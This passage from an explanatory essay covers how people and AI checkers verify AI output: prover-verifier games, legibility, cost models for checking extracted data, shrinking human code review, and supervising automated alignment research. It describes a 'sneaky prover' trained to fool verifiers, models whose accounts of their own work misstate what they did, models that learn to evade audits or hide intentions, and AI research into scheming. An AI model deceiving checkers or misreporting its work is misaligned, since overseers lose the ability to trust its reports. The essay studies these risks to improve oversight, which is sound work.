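In the sample-size example, the sneaky prover would learn that the verifier accepts 184. The next verifier would train on such errors and learn to reject them, so they would no longer earn a reward. The aim is a verifier that accepts the helpful prover's correct solutions (completeness) and rejects any wrong solution that a similar prover could produce (soundness), though real models only approximate this.

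The verifier became harder to fool over successive rounds. The game worked when the verifier had roughly a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. Training became unstable with a much smaller verifier, while a verifier as large as the prover led to solutions that were accurate but hard to read.

Although the prover trained only against another AI model, people also became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end of training, these solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and more often correct. People became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as its errors grew subtler. Kirchner and colleagues warn that this last result comes from a pilot with design flaws. A team wouldn't use a sneaky prover for real work, but its errors might be more realistic as seeded errors than those made by a program that adds a digit.

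Kirchner and colleagues' checkable model was less accurate than the model trained only on correctness, a loss they call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report that the checkable model was right about 60% of the time, compared with 80% for the other model. Kim and Lee tried to avoid the tax by dividing the work between two models. A solver finds the answer by any method, and a translator turns its work into a solution that a verifier can check.

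In Kim and Lee's tests with small models, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%. An ordinary prover-verifier game reached 22.3%, though they note that its prover couldn't reason before writing its solution, which may explain part of the gap. They didn't test whether people could check the translations. This matters because the translator has to keep the solver's answer even when it is wrong, as it was on 43% of the problems, and a checker needs the translation to make those errors visible.

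Without such training, more capable models don't seem to become easier to follow. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) measured how often weak AI models could reach the right answer when given the first part of a stronger model's reasoning. Across 12 open models, the reasoning of more accurate models tended to be less useful to the weak ones (a correlation of −0.39). The trend was loose. The most accurate model ranked 11th for usefulness, but Kimi K2 Thinking, one of the next most accurate, ranked first.

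The prover-verifier experiments all used grade-school math problems with known answers, but developers have no answer key for judging whether a summary of 40 papers is fair. They could train on the parts of the task that have known answers, such as the fields of the table, and hope that the clearer style carries over to the summary, but these experiments didn't test that.

### When it matters how the answer was produced

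If a translator writes the solution that people read, that solution doesn't record how the solver found the answer. Kim and Lee call their translator "faithful", but they mean only that its answer matches the solver's.

An artifact that can be checked on its own, such as a source passage or a formal proof, doesn't have to reflect how the model reached its answer. A proof is valid even if the model found the theorem by guessing. Kirchner and colleagues likewise distinguish legibility, which lets a reader check whether a solution is right, from an explanation of how the model reasoned.

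Training an AI to satisfy its checkers can make errors harder to see when the artifact is the AI's own account of its work. Suppose it writes, "I read all 40 papers and excluded three because they had no control group." A checker can confirm that the three papers had no control group. But the AI may have read only the abstracts, or excluded the three papers because it couldn't open the files. In the second case, it may also have kept other papers that had no control group. The review would then be inconsistent, even though the account is plausible and the three exclusions are justified.

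Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. Users also may not see the full reasoning. Roytburg and colleagues left out several commercial models because their developers provide only summaries of the models' reasoning. For checking claims about what the system did, a log written by separate software is better than the model's stated reasoning. The log lists the files the system opened, the searches it ran and the rule it applied to each paper, so a checker can compare the system's account with it. A log can't show why a model preferred one interpretation to another, so a checker should judge the interpretation on the evidence for it.

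Training a model to make its reasoning look good could make that reasoning less informative. Kirchner and colleagues warn that such pressure might reduce accuracy and encourage the model to hide its intentions, so they suggest using a separate translation model. Training may also make a model less reliable at admitting doubt. The list of unconfirmed items from Husain's data agent is useful only if the model keeps reporting them, and *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) describes the disclosure of failures as unstable under reinforcement learning.

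### An experiment with people

A good test would train four copies of one capable model on the same task. The first copy would earn rewards when people approve its answers without seeing the sources, and the second when people approve answers shown with evidence passages. The third would earn rewards only for correct answers, and the fourth would play a prover-verifier game. People who had no part in the training would then judge the answers without knowing which copy wrote them.

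The researchers should compare detection rates on questions that all four copies got wrong, so that differences in difficulty don't distort the results. About 300 such errors per copy, each judged once, would be enough to distinguish a detection rate of 80% from one of 70%. They should also measure false alarms and calculate how many errors go undetected across all the questions, since a copy whose errors are harder to see might make far fewer of them.

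If people get worse at detecting errors in the first copy's outputs but not in the second's, the main danger is approval given without evidence, and developers can reduce it by giving raters the sources. If people get worse with both, their approval is a risky training signal even when they can see the evidence. The fourth copy would show whether checkability training helps people enough to justify any loss of accuracy.

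Until someone runs such an experiment, a team should keep some of its checks out of training. If a developer rewards a model for passing the team's audit, the model may learn to produce errors that the audit misses, and passing the audit would then no longer be good evidence that the work is right.

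## What checking costs and where it stops scaling

Checking takes people's time, and the errors it catches have to be worth that time. A team could instead accept the AI system's output unchecked or do the work without AI. To compare the three options, it helps to express every cost in minutes, including the damage from an error that slips through:

cost of checking an item = t + p(1 − d)M + [pd + (1 − p)f]R

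As before, p is the share of wrong items, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate. The time to check one item is t, the loss from a missed error is M, and the time to settle an item the checker marks is R. The expected loss per item, counting time spent, is pM if the item goes unchecked and U + eM if a person produces it without AI, where U is the time the work takes and e is the share of items the person gets wrong. Checking is worthwhile when its expected loss is lower than both.

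Working without AI isn't always more accurate. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025) compared data extraction done entirely by people with extraction done by an older Claude model and verified by a person. Across 9,341 data items from six systematic reviews, 11.0% were wrong with the human-only method and 9.0% with the AI-assisted one. The AI-assisted method also saved a median of 41 minutes per study, though the researchers caution that time was hard to track consistently.

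A weaker tool saves much less time. In *Creating efficiencies in the extraction of data from randomized trials*, reviewers took a median of 16.4 minutes to extract the data from a trial by hand and 13.8 minutes to review and correct a text-mining tool's output.

### Why people check, or don't

The person who checks often doesn't bear the consequences of missed errors. If a missed error creates ten hours of work for a hospital but only a moment of embarrassment for the reviewer, the reviewer has a reason to check less than the hospital would like.

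Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argued that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, though not always consciously. Earlier experiments had found that explanations don't stop people from accepting wrong AI answers. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that checking those explanations took about as much effort as doing the task itself.

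Five studies with 731 people tested this. A simulated AI suggested which of four exits led out of a maze, and it was right about 80% of the time. Some people also saw its path drawn on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, the path crossed a wall. On small and medium mazes, the drawn path made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. On the largest mazes, which were tedious to solve by hand, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers.

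The form of the explanation mattered too. When the AI wrote its path as a list of moves ("left, up, right"), people accepted wrong answers about as often as they did with no explanation. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, the 15 people who saw it accepted no wrong answers. In another study, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned 50 cents for a correct maze instead of one cent.

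Following the path in these explanations always revealed the error, though real explanations often don't work this way. The results still support the design rule that an artifact must make checking much easier than doing the task, or people will skip the check.

People's own accounts are consistent with this. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the US in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they checked AI results at least sometimes, and 13% said they always did. Some checked because they were responsible for the result or didn't want to send a client something wrong. Others didn't check because the task was unimportant or because they had grown to trust the AI. One wrote, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step."

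People may claim to check more than they do, and the survey didn't measure how many errors they found. About 11% said they checked when a result looked suspicious. Kelley and colleagues point out that this approach fails when the output contains only errors that are hard to spot. Respondents disliked general warnings that AI makes mistakes and preferred advice to check the results. Some wanted to know how to check quickly.

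### Five ways to check the same table

The 1,000-field table shows how the costs compare. Some of the inputs below come from experiments, and the rest are assumptions.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong fields | 30 of 1,000 | Assumed |
| Time to read a field in the finished table | 5 seconds | Assumed |
| Detection rate when reading the table | 39% | Shafto, errors of meaning |
| False alarm rate when reading the table | 2% | Assumed |
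| Time to compare a field with passages | 33 seconds | CSIRO experiment |
| Detection and false alarm rates with passages | 81% and 16% | Derived from the CSIRO experiment |
| Time to settle a marked field with the full paper | 46 seconds | CSIRO experiment |
| Time to extract one paper by hand | 16.4 minutes | *Creating efficiencies in the extraction of data from randomized trials* |
| Fields that a person working alone gets wrong | 66 of 1,000 | Pooled rate from Garza and colleagues |
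| AI errors that the person repeats | 5 of 30 | Assumed |
| Fields that automatic rules mark | 12 wrong, 12 correct | Assumed |
| AI checker's detection and false alarm rates | 90% and 5% | Assumed |

I also assume that people settle every marked field correctly and that 16.4 minutes is enough to extract 25 fields. The 3% error rate is plausible but may be optimistic. In *Evaluating the Performance of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Data Extraction Automation*, about 2% of the extracted data points were wrong, and the model missed about 3% of those it should have extracted.

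| Method | Human minutes | Errors left | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the table unchecked | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Read the finished table | 107 | 18 | 19 |
| Compare every field with passages | 686 | 6 | 154 |
| Have a person extract the data too, then settle mismatches | 722 | 5 | 61 |
| Run automatic rules, then compare with passages | 682 | 3 | 164 |
| Use an AI checker, then audit 300 accepted fields | 259 | 2 | 96 |

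In the two-extraction method, a false alarm is a mismatch where the AI was right. A person extracting the data alone would take 656 minutes and leave 66 errors, which is worse than accepting the AI's table unchecked.

The times for passages come from members of the public, and trained reviewers are probably faster. In *Creating efficiencies*, a second reviewer verified a whole trial in a median of 8.0 minutes. At that speed, one pass through the 40 papers would take 320 minutes instead of the 550 that the CSIRO figure implies.

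The AI checker's good result depends on two assumed rates. The 90% detection rate is close to the 91% of planted number errors that GPT-5.5 found in machine learning papers, but the 5% false alarm rate is a guess. The audit takes 202 of the 259 minutes and finds less than one error on average. Even if it finds none, as many as nine could remain among the 924 fields the checker accepted. An audit of this size makes more sense for a large batch, because auditing 300 fields drawn from 100 similar tables adds only about two minutes per table.

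False alarms can also add errors, because each one gives someone a chance to replace a right value with a wrong one. If people settle 5% of the marked fields wrongly, passages, with their 154 false alarms, leave 15 errors instead of 6. Rules followed by passages leave 13. The two extractions leave 9, so they now do better than both methods that use passages.

### When the ranking changes

The cost of a missed error determines whether any of these methods is worthwhile. From the formula, checking beats accepting the table unchecked when:

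M > {t + [pd + (1 − p)f]R} ÷ (pd)

With passages, t is 0.55 minutes, and settling marked fields adds an average of 0.14 minutes per field. Since pd is 0.024, checking saves time overall only if a missed error would waste more than about 28 minutes. The next table gives this threshold for each method at three error rates, with the other rates held constant.

| Method | 1% wrong | 3% wrong | 10% wrong |
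|---|---|---|---|
| Read the finished table | 26 min | 9 min | 3 min |
| Compare with passages | 84 min | 28 min | 9 min |
| Two extractions | 85 min | 29 min | 9 min |
| Rules, then passages | 76 min | 26 min | 8 min |
| AI checker and audit | 27 min | 9 min | 3 min |

Checking a field takes about as long when errors are rare, so people spend more time checking for each error they catch. If a missed error wastes an hour, comparing every field with passages saves time overall at a 3% error rate but not at 1%. The visual search experiments suggest that people might also find a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. If so, a missed error would have to waste even more time for checking to be worthwhile, about 112 minutes at a 1% error rate and a 60% detection rate.

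The share of the AI's errors that are repeated has a larger effect on which method leaves the fewest errors. An error counts as repeated if the second worker also makes it, when there are two extractions, or if the checker accepts it, when there is an AI checker.

| Share of errors repeated | Left after two extractions | Left after AI checker and audit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 2 |
| 25% | 8 | 6 |
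| 50% | 15 | 11 |

Checking passages leaves six errors, no matter what share of errors the AI checker accepts. An AI checker that accepts half of the errors therefore leaves more errors than checking passages does, although it is still much faster. Compared with checking rules and then passages, it leaves about eight more errors but takes about 430 fewer minutes, so it is the better choice only if avoiding a missed error is worth less than about an hour of checking.

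*A comparison of error detection rates* (2003) reports how many typing errors different checks caught in data from a Japanese kidney transplant registry. Double entry caught 88.3% of the errors when a different person typed the second copy and 69.0% when the same person did. Reading the data aloud to a second person caught 59.5%. The double-entry checks took 74.8 hours, 29% longer than the 57.9 hours for the reading-aloud checks.

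The gap between those two methods was smaller in a student experiment by Johnson, Verenikina and colleagues (2011), in *Double Entry and Read Aloud Identify More Errors than Visual Checking*. Out of 680 values, an average of 0.47 were still wrong after double entry, 1.14 after reading aloud and 12.42 after visual checking. Only seven students used the reading-aloud method. Each compared the entries on a screen with what the experimenter read out, so the method takes two people's time.

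Using a second AI system instead of a second person saves human time. Suppose the second system also gets 30 fields wrong and repeats half of the first system's errors. The computer then lists 30 mismatches, which a person can settle in about 23 minutes, and the 15 shared errors remain. Reading the finished table would take about five times as long and leave more errors. It makes sense to compare the two systems first and then decide whether the remaining errors justify a slower check.

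### Volume

An AI system can produce ten times as many tables even if no one has ten times as many hours to check them, a problem software companies already have.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company that set out in June 2025 to use AI to double its output per engineer, measured in pull requests (proposed changes to a program). By April 2026, developers were submitting 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them.

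| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many others without comment. If the shares and the volume are measured from the same baseline, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

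The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so the drop in human review did no obvious harm. But He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects and maintenance problems. The company was also unusually keen on AI and put no limit on its use, so other companies may see smaller effects.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) offers further evidence from open-source projects for AI research. From early 2024 to mid-2026, the amount of code from regular contributors rose by a median of 183%, while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines. People reviewed fewer than 30% of the pull requests from the contributors who submitted the most.

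*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites 2025 data from the company Faros AI on more than 10,000 developers. Teams with heavy AI use merged 98% more pull requests, but their review time rose by 91%. AI reviewers alone may not solve this problem. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers who had adopted AI review had no less difficulty keeping up than those who hadn't.

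Any method in which a person looks at every item, including small steps, evidence passages, and double work with a person as the second worker, eventually becomes impractical as volume grows. At the rates above, comparing 100 tables with passages would take more than 1,100 hours. Comparing two AI systems' work stays practical at higher volumes, but the number of mismatches still grows with the output.

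Machine-checked work scales best, because a person can read one specification no matter how many cases it covers. An AI checker also scales fairly well, since the audit doesn't have to grow with the batch. For 100 tables, the AI checker and a single audit would take about 99 hours of human time. Nearly all of that time would be spent on fields the checker marked, about two thirds of which are false alarms. Cutting the checker's false alarm rate from 5% to 1% would reduce the total to about 50 hours.

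*Agentic AI systems are doing more and more work* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports on a conference where Gregor Stewart of the security company SentinelOne described a point at which there is "so much work to audit, that you can't truly be accountable." Stewart expects ordinary companies to adopt methods from safety-critical industries, with AI agents following procedures those industries developed decades ago.

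### Length

A long argument is harder to check than many short ones, because its parts depend on each other. An argument with 40 claims has 780 pairs of claims that could conflict or rely on the same assumption, and one with 80 claims has 3,160. Most pairs don't matter, but someone has to work out which ones do. At 33 seconds a pair, checking would take about seven hours for the first argument and about 29 for the second.

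*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes how correct pieces can add up to a wrong conclusion. The paper considers a plan in which AI agents do the research needed to judge whether the next AI system is scheming, or secretly pursuing its own goals. Suppose the agents write ten papers, and each gives some evidence that the new system isn't scheming. All ten may rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, so together they may be weaker evidence than they appear.

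Suppose each of ten papers has a 20% chance of being misleading. All ten will mislead about once in ten million times if those chances are independent, but 20% of the time if the whole risk comes from one shared assumption. A checker who judges each paper separately can't tell these cases apart. Some shared assumptions are easy to spot, but others are unknown, and a group of papers can be dependent even when every pair of them is independent.

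The researchers expect this problem to grow with the amount of AI research. They suggest having an agent produce a few new results that capture what a large body of work has shown, so that people have fewer pieces to combine. A team could also have an agent pick the most important existing papers, but the team would then have to trust the agent's choice.

Small steps, evidence passages and random audits of single claims don't solve this problem, because they direct the checker to one claim at a time. Two independent analyses can help if they reach different conclusions, but not if both rely on the same assumption. Where a formal proof is possible, machine checking avoids the problem, because the proof checker follows every dependency and can list the axioms. For ordinary reports, an AI system could list the assumptions behind each conclusion, and a person could look for ones that recur, though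 the list would include only assumptions the system recognizes.

### Expertise

Splitting work into steps helps only if somebody can judge the smallest step. When GPT-5-mini split up the hardest expert questions, people without special training still got most of them wrong. Hiring specialists solves this for many subjects, but *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that AI systems may eventually use concepts that no human expert understands.

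Experts may also look for the wrong kinds of error. The paper gives the example of an AI agent that writes a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py". If the model under test can see the name, it knows what the test is for. A person could easily fix this but might not think to check for it, because a human researcher would be unlikely to make the mistake.

Small steps are less useful when the reader lacks expertise, and so are evidence passages if the reader can't understand the source. Audits of an AI checker also become less reliable. If an auditor recognizes only one error in ten, finding no errors in a sample of 300 items shows only that the error rate is probably below 10%, rather than below 1%. Doing the work twice still helps somewhat, because a computer can list the mismatches and the team can decline to use the disputed results, even if nobody can settle them.

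Machine-checked work is the most robust here too, because a reader has to understand what the theorem states but not why it is true. But the statement may depend on thousands of lines of specialized definitions, as with the classification of finite simple groups.

### Judgment

Even when enough experts are available, they sometimes disagree. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* calls the worst cases "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", meaning tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One example is deciding how much an experiment on one AI model reveals about another.

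The paper argues against relying on decomposition because some of the parts will be fuzzy too. A large question about whether a new AI system is safe might contain the smaller question of how relevant a particular experiment is. If a judge gets that wrong, the whole assessment may be wrong. The main proposals for having people supervise AI by splitting up its work assume that one person can judge each part correctly, which won't be true of questions like this. Even so, the researchers think splitting helps as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole. They consider it an open question how often this is true in AI safety research.

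That condition may not be strong enough when every part has to be right. Suppose experts judge a whole argument correctly 70% of the time and each of its parts correctly 90% of the time, with independent mistakes across parts. With three parts, they judge all of them correctly about 73% of the time, so splitting the argument helps slightly. With five parts, this falls to about 59%, so splitting makes the verdict less reliable even though each part is much easier to judge than the whole.

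Splitting can also show where experts disagree, a benefit that doesn't depend on this arithmetic. In the review of 40 papers, two doctors might disagree about whether to recommend the higher dose of the painkiller. If they agree on the size of the benefit and the rate of side effects, the remaining dispute is about how much nausea is worth tolerating for less pain. Readers can then apply their own priorities.

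Small steps remain useful for judgment-dependent work, and evidence passages can settle the facts behind a judgment. Machine checking can't decide the disputed question, because there is no agreed specification to check against. Comparing two versions of the work can reveal a disagreement, but it can't show that either version is wrong. Auditing an AI checker's verdicts doesn't measure its error rate either, because there is no agreed answer to compare them with. Even the experienced researchers in TASTE often disagreed with each other.

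The researchers propose testing remedies on tasks that specialists can judge reliably but other people can't. The specialists' verdicts would serve as the right answers, and an experiment could measure whether splitting the task brings non-specialists' verdicts closer to those answers.
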